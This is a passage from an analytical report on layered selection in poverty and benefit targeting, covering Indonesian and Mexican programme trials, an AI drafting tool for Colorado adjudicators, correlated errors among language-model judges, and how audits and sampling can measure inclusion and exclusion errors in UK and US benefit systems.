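*Efficient candidate screening under multiple tests and implications for fairness* (Cohen, Lipton and Mansour, 2019) shows that when tests are noisier for one group than another, an employer cannot equalise outcomes by giving both groups the same number of tests and applying the same decision rule. This suggests that an agency that wants families with few records to face the same error rates as other families may have to collect more evidence about them or judge them by a different rule.

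### Shortlists for a fixed number of places

When the number of places is fixed, checking approvals can also reduce exclusion, because removing a non-poor recipient frees a place that can go to a poor household further down the list. But many programmes save money by having the second selector review only a shortlist, so any poor household that the first selector leaves off stays excluded.

Suppose the district has 200 places for its 200 poor households, and the first layer ranks households with a formula whose R² is 0.5. Under the joint normal model used earlier, the share of poor households left off depends on the length of the shortlist as follows.

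| Length of shortlist | Poor households left off |
|---|---|
| 200 (equal to the quota) | 43% |
| 300 (1.5 times the quota) | 28% |
| 400 (twice the quota) | 17% |
| 600 (three times the quota) | 5% |

A shortlist of 300 households for 200 places, the ratio Alatas and colleagues used in their combined method, contains about 144 of the 200 poor households. Even a perfect second layer would miss the other 56. The formula alone would give 114 places to poor households, so the second layer reduces exclusion only if it keeps more than 114 of the 144, or 79 per cent. Drawing lots among the 300 would keep about 96 and raise exclusion from 43 to 52 per cent.

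An imperfect second selector can still reduce errors if it adds new information. If the programme averaged two scores for every household, each with an R² of 0.5 and errors independent of the other's, the exclusion error would be 34 per cent. Programmes use shortlists because scoring every household twice costs more than rescoring only some of them.

The diminishing gains in the table follow a general rule. *The Price of Local Fairness in Multistage Selection* (Emelianov, Arvanitakis and colleagues, 2019) proves that, when the number of final places is fixed, letting more people through the earlier stages never lowers the highest achievable share of good candidates among those selected, and each equal increase adds no more than the one before. Raising that share also reduces the share of good candidates missed, because the number of places is fixed. The proof assumes that the selector knows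 how every trait relates to the outcome and uses the best possible rule at each stage. A village meeting might do worse with a longer list, since the Indonesian meetings seemed to become less accurate as villagers tired.

The second layer may be unable to help households that the first layer consistently underrates. Bower, Strauss and colleagues show in *Fair Pipelines* (2017) that a group's relative chances multiply across stages. If poor widows are 0.9 times as likely as other poor people to reach the shortlist, and 0.9 times as likely to be chosen from it, they are 0.81 times as likely to get the benefit. The second layer could favour widows to compensate, but if only two reach the shortlist, it can select no more than two.

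The calculation requires the agency to judge the first layer by how many poor households it passes, not by how well it applies its own narrower test. Bower and colleagues give the example of a job applicant who would do the work well but has a bad résumé. Similarly, a layer that checks for complete documents may make no mistakes in checking and still exclude poor families whose papers are missing.

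These losses are easy to overlook because a two-stage selector observes final outcomes only for people who pass both stages, as *Learning Fair Policies for Multi-stage Selection Problems from Observational Data* (2023) describes. An agency that checked the second layer's decisions on the shortlist of 300 could find no mistakes, even though 56 of the district's 200 poor households never made the shortlist.

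## Trials of layered selection, by villagers, officials and AI

Agencies rarely know the error rates needed in the formulas for combining layers, or how often two selectors make the same mistakes. A trial can measure the combined result directly. In the third arm of Alatas and colleagues' Indonesian experiment, villagers drew up a shortlist and officials then applied the PMT to it.

### A village shortlist followed by a formula

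In 217 neighbourhoods, villagers ranked every household along the string, as in the community method. The facilitator told them at the start that government enumerators would check the lowest-ranked households. The enumerators then visited one and a half times as many households as there were places, recorded the PMT traits and gave the places to those with the lowest scores.

Alatas and colleagues had good reasons to expect that checking villagers' rankings with a formula would work. The formula could remove any well-off relatives whom local leaders had put on the list, and villagers who knew about the check would have more reason to rank honestly. Enumerators would also have fewer homes to visit.

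| | PMT | Meeting | Meeting, then PMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| All households misclassified | 30% | 33% | 33% |
| Poor households excluded | 52% | 54% | 53% |
| Non-poor households selected | 18% | 23% | 22% |
| Rank correlation with neighbours' private rankings | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Cost per village | $146 | $65 | $166 |
| Cost including residents' time | $153 | $110 | $213 |

The combined method's error rate was 2.9 percentage points higher than that of the PMT alone. The difference is significant only at the 10 per cent level, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about zero to six points worse, so the combined method is unlikely to be more accurate. Running both methods in full would have cost $211 per village. Visiting fewer homes saved about $45 of that, less than the meeting cost.

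Most of the extra mistakes were payments to non-poor households. With a fixed number of places, the exclusion of poor households should have risen too, but in the data it barely did. The survey covered only about nine households per neighbourhood, and by chance it seems to have included more recipients in the combined arm (about 31 per cent of households) than in the PMT arm (28 per cent).

Residents were no more satisfied with the combined method than with the PMT. Among neighbourhood heads, 76 per cent called the combined method appropriate, compared with 57 per cent for the PMT and 94 per cent for the meeting alone.

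### Why the combination did not help

Under the joint normal model used earlier, this design should have reduced errors. If the meeting and the formula each had an R² of 0.5 and independent errors, the design would exclude 38 per cent of the poor, compared with 43 per cent for the formula alone and 34 per cent for an average of the two rankings.

The gap between 38 and 34 per cent comes from how the programme combined the two rankings. Once the shortlist was complete, the villagers' order no longer counted, so a family that the meeting ranked poorest was still excluded if its large house gave it a high score. Enumerators could not add back a family that the meeting had left off. A household therefore had to be on the villagers' shortlist and also score as poor under the formula, so the programme kept the formula's specification errors and added the meeting's omissions.

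There are two possible reasons why the result was no better than the PMT alone. The villagers' ranking followed consumption less closely than the PMT did, partly because the villagers had a different idea of need. Their errors may also have overlapped with the formula's, since villagers and enumerators could see the same houses and motorbikes. The experiment does not separate these explanations. Alatas and colleagues also point out that the check was designed mainly to prevent favouritism, and they had found little of it.

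The second layer does seem to have corrected one kind of mistake. Without the PMT check, meetings misclassified a larger share of the households they ranked late than of those they ranked early, probably because people had tired. In the combined arm, that gap almost disappeared. Meetings ranked households in random order, so a household's place in the order was unrelated to its PMT score, and these errors were as close to independent as a field trial is likely to get. However, the estimates for both arms are imprecise.

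Alatas and colleagues suggest reversing the order, so that the formula produces the first list and villagers can add very poor households to it. Indonesia's later $1,000 programme did something similar. Residents were more satisfied with it than with a PMT, but its selections matched household consumption slightly less well.

### Leaders' lists in the national programme

Indonesia had already used two layers on a much larger scale. Its Direct Cash Assistance programme, launched in 2005, paid about $10 a month to 19.2 million households. Enumerators met neighbourhood leaders to list households that might qualify, then surveyed their assets and applied a PMT. Alatas and colleagues cite a World Bank estimate for 2005–06 that took the poorest third as the target group. By that estimate, 45 per cent of the money went to households outside the group, and 47 per cent of the group received nothing.

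These figures imply, by the coverage identity, that the programme reached about 32 per cent of households. A lottery of that size would have missed 68 per cent of the target group, so the two layers together did much better than chance. They also appear to have done slightly better than the village shortlists, which missed 53 per cent of the poor. But the two figures are based on different poverty lines, and the experiment covered only three provinces, so this comparison does not show that a few leaders make a better shortlist than a meeting does.

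The national estimate also can't show which layer excluded the missing 47 per cent. Leaders may have left those families off the list, or the formula may have overestimated their living standards. These errors need different remedies, and telling them apart requires a survey that follows households through each step.

### Where Mexico's programme lost poor households

Such a survey exists for Oportunidades, a Mexican cash programme that expanded into towns and cities in 2002. Surveying every urban home would have been expensive, so the government advertised the programme and asked families to apply at temporary offices. Staff typed each applicant's traits into a computer, which calculated a score at once. Officials were then supposed to visit applicants who passed to check their answers.

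Coady and Parker (2005), in *Program Participation under Means-Testing and Self-Selection Targeting Methods*, used answers from 9,817 households in the areas covered. The survey asked whether they knew about the programme, knew where to apply, had applied and had been accepted.

| | Poor | Just above the cutoff | Better off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not know about the programme | 31% | 42% | 60% |
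| Knew about it but not where to apply | 7% | 10% | 10% |
| Knew where but did not apply | 7% | 11% | 10% |
| Applied but were not accepted | 11% | 16% | 8% |
| Accepted | 44% | 22% | 12% |

The programme missed 56 per cent of poor households, and four-fifths of those had never applied. Households count as poor here if they fell below the programme's own cutoff when the researchers applied its formula to separate survey data. Every excluded household in the first column therefore qualified under the programme's rule, and the table does not count specification errors in the formula.

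About 55 per cent of poor households applied and the programme accepted 80 per cent of those, so 44 per cent of poor households got through both layers and 56 per cent were excluded. Accepting every poor applicant would have reduced exclusion only to 45 per cent. If every poor household had applied, with the same acceptance rate, exclusion would have been 20 per cent.

The programme could not have achieved that second result with its actual budget. It had enough places for only 58 per cent of the poor households in these areas, so at least 42 per cent would have missed out under any method. Some of the rejections also happened because more poor families applied than the government had planned for, and officials had to ration places, sometimes on a first-come, first-served basis.

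Relying on applications kept many better-off families out. Only about 20 per cent of better-off families applied, compared with 38 per cent of those just above the cutoff. *Targeting Social Transfers to the Poor in Mexico* (Coady and Parker, 2009), a later study of the same programme, found that the two layers were complementary, with self-selection mainly removing high-income households and the means test mainly removing middle-income ones. *Targeting Performance under Self-selection and Administrative Targeting Methods* (Coady and Parker, 2009) adds that the means test becomes more important as more people learn about the programme.

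The figures for better-off households are less reliable than the rest. The survey shows that 12 per cent of them received the benefit, while administrative records show 3.5 per cent. For poor households the two sources agree closely, at 44 per cent in the survey and 45 per cent in the records.

#### A layer that does not assess need

Some steps exclude people without anyone judging how poor they are. In Missouri, people who apply for SNAP food benefits must complete an interview, usually by calling a state phone line. *Due Process on Hold* (Daw, Pache and Zhou, 2026) uses court documents to show that the line was so congested that nearly half of all denials came from uncompleted interviews. Not all of those applicants were eligible, but the state denied them without checking.

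Callers abandoned 32 per cent of the calls that reached the interview queue. Many of them had no other source of help and called again, which lengthened the queue. The error rate of this layer therefore rises with the number of people who need it. Daw and colleagues cite a field experiment in Los Angeles in which approvals rose by 6 per cent when applicants could call for an interview at a time that suited them. These findings suggest that an automated interviewer could reduce exclusion by answering more calls, even if it judged eligibility no better than a caseworker.

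### AI drafts edited by officials in Colorado

*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of an AI tool for unemployment benefit adjudicators in Colorado. When a worker who has left a job claims the benefit, an adjudicator often has to question the worker and the former employer before deciding. The researchers' tool suggested topics and drafted questions, which the adjudicator could edit. Because claimants' data could not leave the state's own systems, the tool used a small model, a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, trained further on 46,000 examples based on past claims.

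Eight adjudicators worked through a sample of 200 old claims, using the tool one week and working without it the next. The researchers assigned each claim to four adjudicators, two with the tool and two without, and collected 788 drafts. Six reviewers from the state's quality-assurance team and senior management then made 1,598 comparisons between pairs of drafts for the same claim, without knowing who or what had written them.

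The reviewers clearly preferred drafts that an adjudicator had edited to the model's unedited drafts, so human editing improved the AI's work. But they showed no clear preference between drafts by adjudicators who had the tool and drafts by adjudicators who did not. The tool saved an average of four seconds per claim, which could easily be due to chance, and raised the average number of questions from 3.8 to 4.3.

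Reviewers preferred the model's unedited drafts to the questions the state had originally sent in 54 per cent of comparisons, and preferred the originals in 31 per cent. Questions from adjudicators working without the tool also beat the originals, by 56 to 26 per cent. All eight adjudicators called the tool useful, and without the unassisted group it would have looked like a success. The state had not chosen the unassisted adjudicators at random, they had no backlog to clear, and they knew that someone was studying their work. Any of these could explain why they did better than their colleagues had in ordinary conditions.

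Magesh and colleagues did find a benefit for two adjudicators who said the tool often suggested topics they would otherwise have missed. Reviewers strongly preferred these two adjudicators' assisted drafts to their unassisted ones. Their unassisted drafts had been worse than their colleagues', but the difference disappeared when they used the tool. This fits the idea that a layer helps most when it supplies something the other lacks, but the evidence comes from only two people, whom the researchers grouped together because of what the two said about the tool.

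The adjudicators edited most of the model's drafts before sending them. They sent 22 per cent unchanged and discarded about 1 per cent. Staff with heavier caseloads might edit less.

The trial ended once the questions were written, before any claimant answered them or any adjudicator made a decision, so it didn't measure exclusion or inclusion errors. Better questions could still matter a great deal, because the answers add facts that a second reader couldn't get from the same file.

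### How often different models make the same mistake

An agency could also use a second AI model to check the first, but the two may make the same mistakes. Kohli's nine language models were worth only about two independent votes, and newer, stronger models share even more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs. Each model was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the formula Kohli used, the three were worth 1.4 independent judges.

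A majority vote of the three was right 93.3 per cent of the time, barely above the average for a single model. On a second set of 300 pairs, the vote was right 68 per cent of the time and the average model 71 per cent, although the scoring counted ties as errors.

Using models from different companies did not make their errors less correlated. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between three versions of Google's Gemini. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Earlier research typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but the comparison is rough because the human figures come from separate studies.

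None of these tasks involved deciding who qualifies for a benefit. The closest is a test by Kim and colleagues in which 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the differences between their ratings and human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. Some of this correlation may come from errors in the human ratings. If a person rates a résumé too low, every model's rating of it will appear too high.

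#### Missing information

Models can make the same mistake because they lack the same information. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. Two of the ten hardest questions asked about a 2014 administrative resolution that the researchers had not supplied. Another depended on a 2024 court ruling that was probably too recent for the models' training data. Consulting more models does not help when none of them has the document, just as more readers could not help the unemployed woman whose file still listed her old job.

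Shared mistakes also distort measurements of accuracy. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their answers as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. An agency that uses a second model to estimate its selector's error rate is therefore likely to underestimate it.

#### When every model is wrong

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, sets a limit on what any combination of models can achieve. Let β be the share of cases that every model gets wrong. A system that chooses among the models' answers can then be right in at most

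1 − β

of cases. The limit applies to a majority vote, to software that sends each case to the most suitable model, and to a chain in which a stronger model takes over when a weaker one is unsure.

Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed the same 17 problems, or 5.2 per cent. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted that all would fail on only 2.3 per cent. Because 17 is a small count, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true share is wide, from 3.0 to 8.1 per cent.

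Correlations between pairs of checkers can't determine β, as an example with three checkers shows. Each checker wrongly refuses 10 per cent of poor families, and the refusals of any two overlap on 3 per cent of poor families, so the correlation between their mistakes is 0.22.

| Where the shared mistakes fall | Refused by all three | Refused by a majority |
|---|---|---|
| Each pair shares mistakes about different families | 0% | 9% |
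| All three share mistakes about the same families | 3% | 3% |

The first pattern is better if one approval is enough, because every poor family gets through, but the second is better under a majority vote. An agency therefore needs to count how often all its checkers fail together, using cases whose correct answers it already knows. Hossain and colleagues likewise found that the best way to combine judges depended on the pattern of their shared errors.

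Even when one of the models is right, it is difficult to tell which. Chen's best single model answered 92.3 per cent of a mixed set of questions correctly, and at least one of 15 models was right on 96.7 per cent. Four methods of choosing a model for each question were right hardly more often than the best single model. One of them asked GPT-5 mini to choose, and it picked the same model every time.

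#### Mixing strong and weak models

Hossain and colleagues made a panel's votes more independent by mixing very different models. The errors of leading models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small open-weight models. Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones raised it from the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges to 3.8.

Adding a checker that makes different mistakes helps only if it does not make too many, and the larger panel was not always more accurate than GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On the first set of pairs, its majority was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for those three. On the second set, the figures were 71.3 per cent for the larger panel and 68.0 per cent for the three.

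### What a second layer has to add

The tests of AI models give strong evidence that adding similar agents helps little, though they involved other kinds of work. They show less about what to add instead. The poverty trials suggest that a useful second layer has different information or a different specification, but Indonesia's combined method had both and still did no better than the formula alone. The rule for settling disagreements also matters, and in Indonesia's method the villagers could not overrule the formula.

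For an AI pipeline, this implies that a second agent with the same file and instruction will mostly catch random slips. An agent that can check a more recent payroll record, or a caseworker who phones the family, could also correct an outdated job record. Neither would help the family with the large house and the sick earner if they had to apply the PMT's definition of need.

These trials do not test that inference directly. The Indonesian experiment varied the whole method at once, Coady and Parker observed a programme that was already running, and the Colorado trial stopped before any decision. A direct test would keep the number of agents fixed and randomly vary whether the second agent sees new evidence, whether it applies a broader definition of need, and whether it can approve a household that the first agent refused. Researchers would then compare the selections with separately measured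 consumption, including that of households that never applied.

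## Which errors each kind of audit can detect

Few agencies can run a trial like that. Most check a sample of decisions they have already made, and the errors they find depend on which households they sample and what they compare the decisions with. Auditors can reapply the eligibility specification to each case, or they can measure each household's need independently, usually with a consumption survey.

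| Whom auditors sample | Errors found by re-applying the specification | Errors found by measuring need |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | Payments that the rule does not allow | Payments to non-poor households, whatever the cause |
| Rejected applicants | Refusals that the rule does not justify | Refusals of poor applicants, whatever the cause |
| Everyone, including people who never applied | Both of the above, plus eligible people who never applied | All inclusion and exclusion errors |

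Auditors who re-apply the specification can find only execution errors. If they put the family with the large house and the sick earner through the PMT again, they get the same score and record the refusal as correct. Measuring the family's consumption would reveal the mistake, but not whether it came from the specification or from the way staff applied it, so auditors need both checks to find the cause.

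Auditors also need evidence from outside the case file. If they only reread the file of the unemployed woman whose old job is still on record, they will agree with the decision to refuse her.

Error rates from different audits are hard to compare. The US Department of Veterans Affairs' inspector general (VA OIG) checked automated decisions on benefits for veterans' survivors and found legal errors in at least 2 per cent. The Social Security Administration's inspector general (SSA OIG, 2026) estimated that employees had processed about 38 per cent of a group of urgent payments inaccurately. These figures do not show that software is more accurate than staff, because the urgent payments were unusual cases and the two audits counted different things as errors.

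The list from which auditors draw their cases, called the sampling frame, also limits what they can find. In Mexico's Oportunidades programme, four-fifths of the poor households that missed out had never applied, so a sample of rejected applicants would have included none of them. An audit by phone can miss the same people as a programme that selects by phone. Pritadrajati notes that 15 per cent of people in Togo lived in households without a phone and so risked exclusion from the country's emergency cash programme. Suppose 15 per cent of a country's poor have no phone and get nothing, and the programme misses half of the rest. The true exclusion error is 57.5 per cent, but auditors who call a random sample of phone owners would report 50 per cent. They could avoid this by choosing areas at random and listing every dwelling in them, though they would still miss people who sleep on the street.

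### How large a sample auditors need

Suppose a region has 100,000 households, of which 20,000 are poor. A programme has 20,000 places and gives half of them to non-poor households, so its inclusion and exclusion errors are both 50 per cent. If the true rate is p and auditors estimate it from n randomly chosen households, 95 per cent of such estimates fall within

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

of the truth. A random sample of 1,000 recipients therefore measures inclusion error to within about 3 percentage points.

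That sample also implies that about 10,000 poor households receive the benefit, but auditors can calculate the exclusion error rate from this only if they know how many poor households there are. The correct number, 20,000, gives a rate of 50 per cent, while an old estimate of 15,000 would give 33 per cent and an estimate of 25,000 would give 60 per cent. Even with the correct number, auditors can't tell which poor households missed out, because the sample contains no excluded households.

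A sample of 1,000 households from the whole population contains about 200 poor households, roughly half of them without the benefit. Auditors can use it to estimate the exclusion error rate to within about 7 points and to see what the excluded households have in common. The sample also contains only about 200 recipients, so the margin of error for the inclusion error rate widens to about 7 points.

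| Sample | Margin for inclusion error | Margin for exclusion error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 recipients | 3 points | Unknown without a count of the poor |
| 1,000 from the whole population | 7 points | 7 points |
| 1,000 recipients and 1,000 non-recipients | 3 points | 4 points |

Auditors combine the two samples in the last row by weighting each by the size of its group (20,000 recipients and 80,000 non-recipients). All these margins assume that auditors measure need correctly and draw households one by one. Surveys usually visit clusters of neighbouring households to save on travel, which tends to widen the margins.

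Auditors need a much larger general sample to measure errors within a small group. Suppose that 1,000 of the 20,000 poor households speak a minority language. A sample of 1,000 from the whole population would contain about ten of them, and the margin for their exclusion error would be about 31 points. To reduce it to 10 points, auditors would need 96 such households, which means a general sample of about 9,600. If they have a separate list of the group, they can interview 96 households from it instead.

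Often no such list exists. When the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) checked one of its fraud models for unfair treatment, it could test only age, one of the nine characteristics that equality law protects. Too few of the claimants the model flagged had answered an optional questionnaire about the others, according to *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog.

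### Why reviews of risky cases need a random sample alongside

Reviewers' time is limited, so agencies often check the claims that look most likely to be wrong. They find more errors per review this way, but the error rate among those claims is not the programme's overall rate.

Suppose that 10,000 of 100,000 claims are wrong. A model picks 5,000 claims for review, and 1,500 of them turn out to be wrong. An agency that took this 30 per cent as its overall error rate would be three times too high. It would also not know that 8,500 wrong claims remain among the 95,000 that nobody reviewed. A random sample of 1,000 of those would contain about 89 wrong claims, and the agency could then calculate

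Overall error rate = 0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 8.9% = 10%

The agency could also give every claim a known chance of review, with a higher chance for risky ones, and weight each reviewed claim by the inverse of that chance. A claim with a 1 per cent chance would stand for 100 claims. This method fails if some claims have no chance of review. A random sample also helps to keep the model up to date, because a model trained only on claims it selected may keep missing the same kinds of error.

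DWP reviews both random and targeted samples of claims for Universal Credit, the UK's main benefit for people of working age. The random sample is used for its annual statistics, while a programme called Targeted Case Review examines claims at higher risk of being wrong. In 2024–25, staff found errors in 24 per cent of the random cases and 20 per cent of the targeted ones. This difference does not show that targeting did worse than chance, because the annual exercise counts any error of 10p or more, while the targeted programme looks for larger ones. DWP has separately concluded that targeting finds errors in about 12 percentage points more of the claims reviewed. The figures are compatible if random cases would show far fewer errors under the targeted programme's standard. The comparison sample therefore needs the same reviewers and the same definition of an error.

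DWP has used such a comparison for another model, which flags requests for advances on a first Universal Credit payment. Caseworkers receive flagged requests mixed with control cases, with the risk scores removed so they can't influence decisions. The National Audit Office reports that the model was about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as a random control group.

A control group can show that a model beats chance without measuring precisely how much fraud there is. Beyond The Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026) summarises the department's explanation to MPs that it cannot give a precise fraud rate for advances because it has no formal programme of random checks on them. In the letter itself, DWP put the fraud at between nothing and £60 million in 2024–25. DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model*,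 gives the total paid in advances that year as £0.8 billion, so the upper figure is about 7.5 per cent of the total. Over three years, caseworkers rejected about 7,000 requests flagged by the model, but nobody can say what share of the fraud this was without a firm figure for all fraud.

### The UK's live test of a model that picks claims for review

In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reported that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) was testing an AI model to identify claims for review. DWP says the model only helps to select cases and that staff make all the decisions. Researchers warned that it could disadvantage some claimants. A year earlier, the targeted programme had picked claims by simple rules or at random.

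A parliamentary answer given a month before the press report shows why the wording matters. An MP had asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, what proportion were upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic. UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) records the minister's reply, which gave no rates and said that the department does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". The reply is consistent with the test because a review is a separate step from an investigation. But reviewers pass claims to the counter-fraud team when they suspect fraud, so a claim that a model picks can still reach investigators.

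Selection for review can also harm people whose claims are correct. Claimants have two weeks to send the evidence a reviewer asks for, and DWP can suspend their payments if they miss the deadline. An eligible person who is too ill to respond could lose money because of the review itself, which would be a new execution error. To measure this, DWP would need to count suspensions among claims that later prove correct.

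The advances model shows what a fairness check of the new model should cover. DWP found that the advances model referred too many requests from people aged 45 and over and from non-UK nationals, relative to the fraud that caseworkers confirmed. Yet the IMA (2026), which monitors EU citizens' rights in the UK, said DWP had assured it that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. Both can be true, because other traits in the data may differ between UK and non-UK nationals. Auditors who inspect only a model's inputs can therefore miss a disparity in its results. *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, by Big Brother Watch, a campaign group that obtained internal documents, reports that tests of the advances model and several pilot tools also found disparities by relationship status and reported illness.

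DWP judges the review programme mainly by estimated savings, which it expected to reach £13.6 billion by March 2030. Reviewers also correct underpayments, but doing so does not save money. A model trained to maximise savings would therefore tend to pass over claimants who receive too little.

The department's annual random sample is better suited to finding underpayments. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) puts underpayments across all DWP benefits at £4.9 billion in 2025–26, compared with £9.9 billion in overpayments. About £3.7 billion of the underpayments came from claimants' own mistakes, such as not reporting that a disability had got worse. The auditor treats that part as lawful spending, so it does not affect his opinion on the accounts. The sample is drawn from existing claims, so the estimate leaves out people who never claimed. The sample belongs in the first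 row of the audit table, in the column for re-applying the specification, although it also finds recipients who get too little.

### Complaints, appeals and public lists

Complaints can reveal faults that auditors did not think to look for. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) describes a claimant whose reviews caused her severe mental distress. DWP is supposed to leave at least six months between reviews, but it twice started a new one sooner. An independent examiner upheld two of her complaints, that DWP gave her wrong advice on service charges and that it did not act on her requests to speak to its welfare team. A sample that measures whether payments are correct would not record the harm from repeated reviews. That harm could grow with automated selection, since a model that relies on slowly changing traits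 may keep picking the same people for review.

One case doesn't show how common the problem is. For *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) interviewed 22 claimants who had been through targeted reviews. Interviews like these can identify recurring problems but can't measure how often they occur.

The number of complaints depends on people's willingness and ability to complain as well as on the number of errors. Suppose one office wrongly refuses 1,000 families and 20 per cent of them appeal, while another wrongly refuses 2,000 and 5 per cent appeal. The second office makes twice as many errors but receives half as many justified appeals.

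In Alatas and colleagues' Indonesian experiment, too, community meetings drew far fewer complaints than the PMT but produced slightly more errors, as measured by consumption.

Some errors almost never lead to an appeal. A non-poor family that receives a benefit has no reason to object, and a family that never applied has no decision to contest. Rejected applicants can also face practical barriers. Wits University notes that people refused South Africa's automated grant could appeal only online, so those without a device or connection struggled to challenge the decision. A low appeal rate in such a system is weak evidence that its refusals are correct.

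Publishing the list of recipients lets neighbours report both kinds of error. They can name a comfortable family on the list and a poor one missing from it, even if the missing family never applied. In a social audit, residents meet publicly to compare official records with what they know. India's 2005 law on guaranteed rural employment required village assemblies to hold these audits. But the programme offered work to any rural household that asked, so the audits mainly checked wages and building works, not whether officials had identified the poor.

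Evidence from Indonesia's subsidised rice programme is closer to poverty targeting. *Tangible Information and Citizen Empowerment* reports an experiment in which the government mailed eligible households cards explaining their entitlement, and the subsidy they received rose by 26 per cent. Publicising the information in the village raised the subsidy further. The cards reduced execution errors at the delivery stage by helping households claim what the rule already gave them, but they could not help a poor family that the formula had left off the list.

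Residents at a public meeting would probably judge need by local standards, as the Indonesian villagers did, and may hesitate to challenge a powerful neighbour. Publishing a list also lets everyone see which residents are poor. An agency can use these meetings to find cases worth checking, but it still needs a random sample to estimate error rates.

### Tests suited to software

An agency can run software on the same case a thousand times, or on invented cases, which it can't easily do with a caseworker or a village meeting. Most of these tests check whether the software follows its specification, so they can replace part of an audit of execution errors but not a survey of need.

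#### Seeded cases with known answers

Testers can slip invented applications into the normal flow of work and see whether each gets the right decision. Unlike a question typed directly into a model, a seeded case can test the whole pipeline, from a blurred payslip to the final letter. If the software decides all n randomly generated cases correctly, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate on cases of that kind is below about

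3 ÷ n

If all 300 test decisions are correct, the upper limit on the error rate is 1 per cent. That limit applies only to the kind of case the auditors invented, so they learn little from 300 simple applications about errors affecting families with irregular earnings.

Researchers have tried this approach outside live systems, for example in Simpson and colleagues' test of rules with nested exceptions, but seeding a working benefit system is still only a proposal. The invented applicants would need matching entries in tax and civil registers, so testers would probably have to use a copy of the system and its databases. Someone other than the developer should work out the correct answers, for the reasons shown by the tests of rules written as code.

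#### Paired cases that differ in one detail

Testers can also submit the same application twice with one detail changed. The decision should stay the same if the detail is irrelevant, such as the applicant's name, and should change if it affects eligibility, such as income that crosses the limit.

Suppose that testers submit 1,000 pairs of applications that are identical except that one has a name typical of a majority group and the other a name typical of a minority group. The software refuses only the minority version in 30 pairs and only the majority version in 10. Random variation between runs would split these 40 pairs about evenly, and would produce a split at least this uneven only about 0.2 per cent of the time. The refusal rates differ by 2 percentage points, a gap that auditors would be unlikely to detect in a household survey with only a few dozen minority families.

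Kearney and colleagues tried a related design, placing different people's conversations before identical benefit questions. Testers can generate as many pairs as they like, so the method works even when the minority is small. But paired cases show only how the software treats the detail that differs. If the minority's real employment records are more often out of date, its members will be wrongly refused more often, even by software that ignores their names.

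#### Parallel runs before launch

In a parallel run, the old and new systems decide the same applications, but only the old system's decisions take effect. Suppose they disagree on 1,000 of 10,000 applications. Auditors visit the households behind a random 200 of these disagreements and find that the new system was right in 120 cases, or 60 per cent. The new system would then make about 200 fewer mistakes than the old one, with a 95 per cent range from about 60 to 340.

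Auditors should also visit some of the households on which the systems agree, because both may be wrong. A parallel run can't show how applicants will behave once the new rule affects their payments.

Aiken and colleagues made a similar comparison when they tested targeting methods in Bangladesh. DWP also pilots changes before expanding them, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP's approach to innovation*. Running an AI agent in parallel with caseworkers, then visiting a random sample of applicants, would combine both approaches, but this has not been tried for poverty targeting.

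#### Tests after each model update

An agency should repeat its tests whenever the model, the instruction, the rules or the linked databases change. It should also repeat them on a schedule, because a hosted model's accuracy can change while its name stays the same, as Claude Opus 4.6's did in Simpson and colleagues' tests.

Testers should compare the answers to each case as well as the total scores. A model could score 95 out of 100 before and after an update but fail a different five cases afterward, and those might all involve the same kind of family. The agency should also keep some cases secret, since a developer who knows every test can adjust the software to pass without making it more accurate on other cases.

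Models that learn from their own results need new tests whether or not a supplier is involved. DWP feeds caseworkers' findings back into the advances model, so the department has to keep updating its assessment of the model's fairness, as the National Audit Office points out.

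## Quality control of US food benefits and the use of AI in case review

SNAP, the main US food-benefit programme, helped about 42 million Americans a month buy food in 2024. One review checks its payments to recipients, and a separate review checks cases in which a state refused, suspended or ended benefits. Under a 2025 law, states can owe hundreds of millions of dollars a year for payment errors, but wrongful refusals carry no comparable penalty. States are now turning to AI to reduce payment errors.

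### How auditors count payment errors

The federal government has always paid for SNAP benefits, while states decide who qualifies and for how much. Each month, state auditors draw a random sample of recipient households, reread their case files, interview them again and collect new evidence, as Chohlas-Wood (2026) explains in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*. The auditors can discover facts that a household never reported, such as a job.

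Auditors ignore small differences. Better Government Lab's *QC Data Workshop* (2026), which summarises a meeting with staff from 15 states, describes two comparisons.

1. Auditors compare the benefit the household received in the sampled month with the amount it should have received, given its circumstances that month. If the two differ by $58 or less, the tolerance for the 2026 fiscal year, they record no error.
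2. If the difference is larger, they look at the household's circumstances when the state last approved it. They record an error only if this comparison also gives a difference above $58, and they usually record the smaller of the two amounts.

The second comparison keeps many changes that happened after approval out of the count. The federal government then estimates each state's rate:

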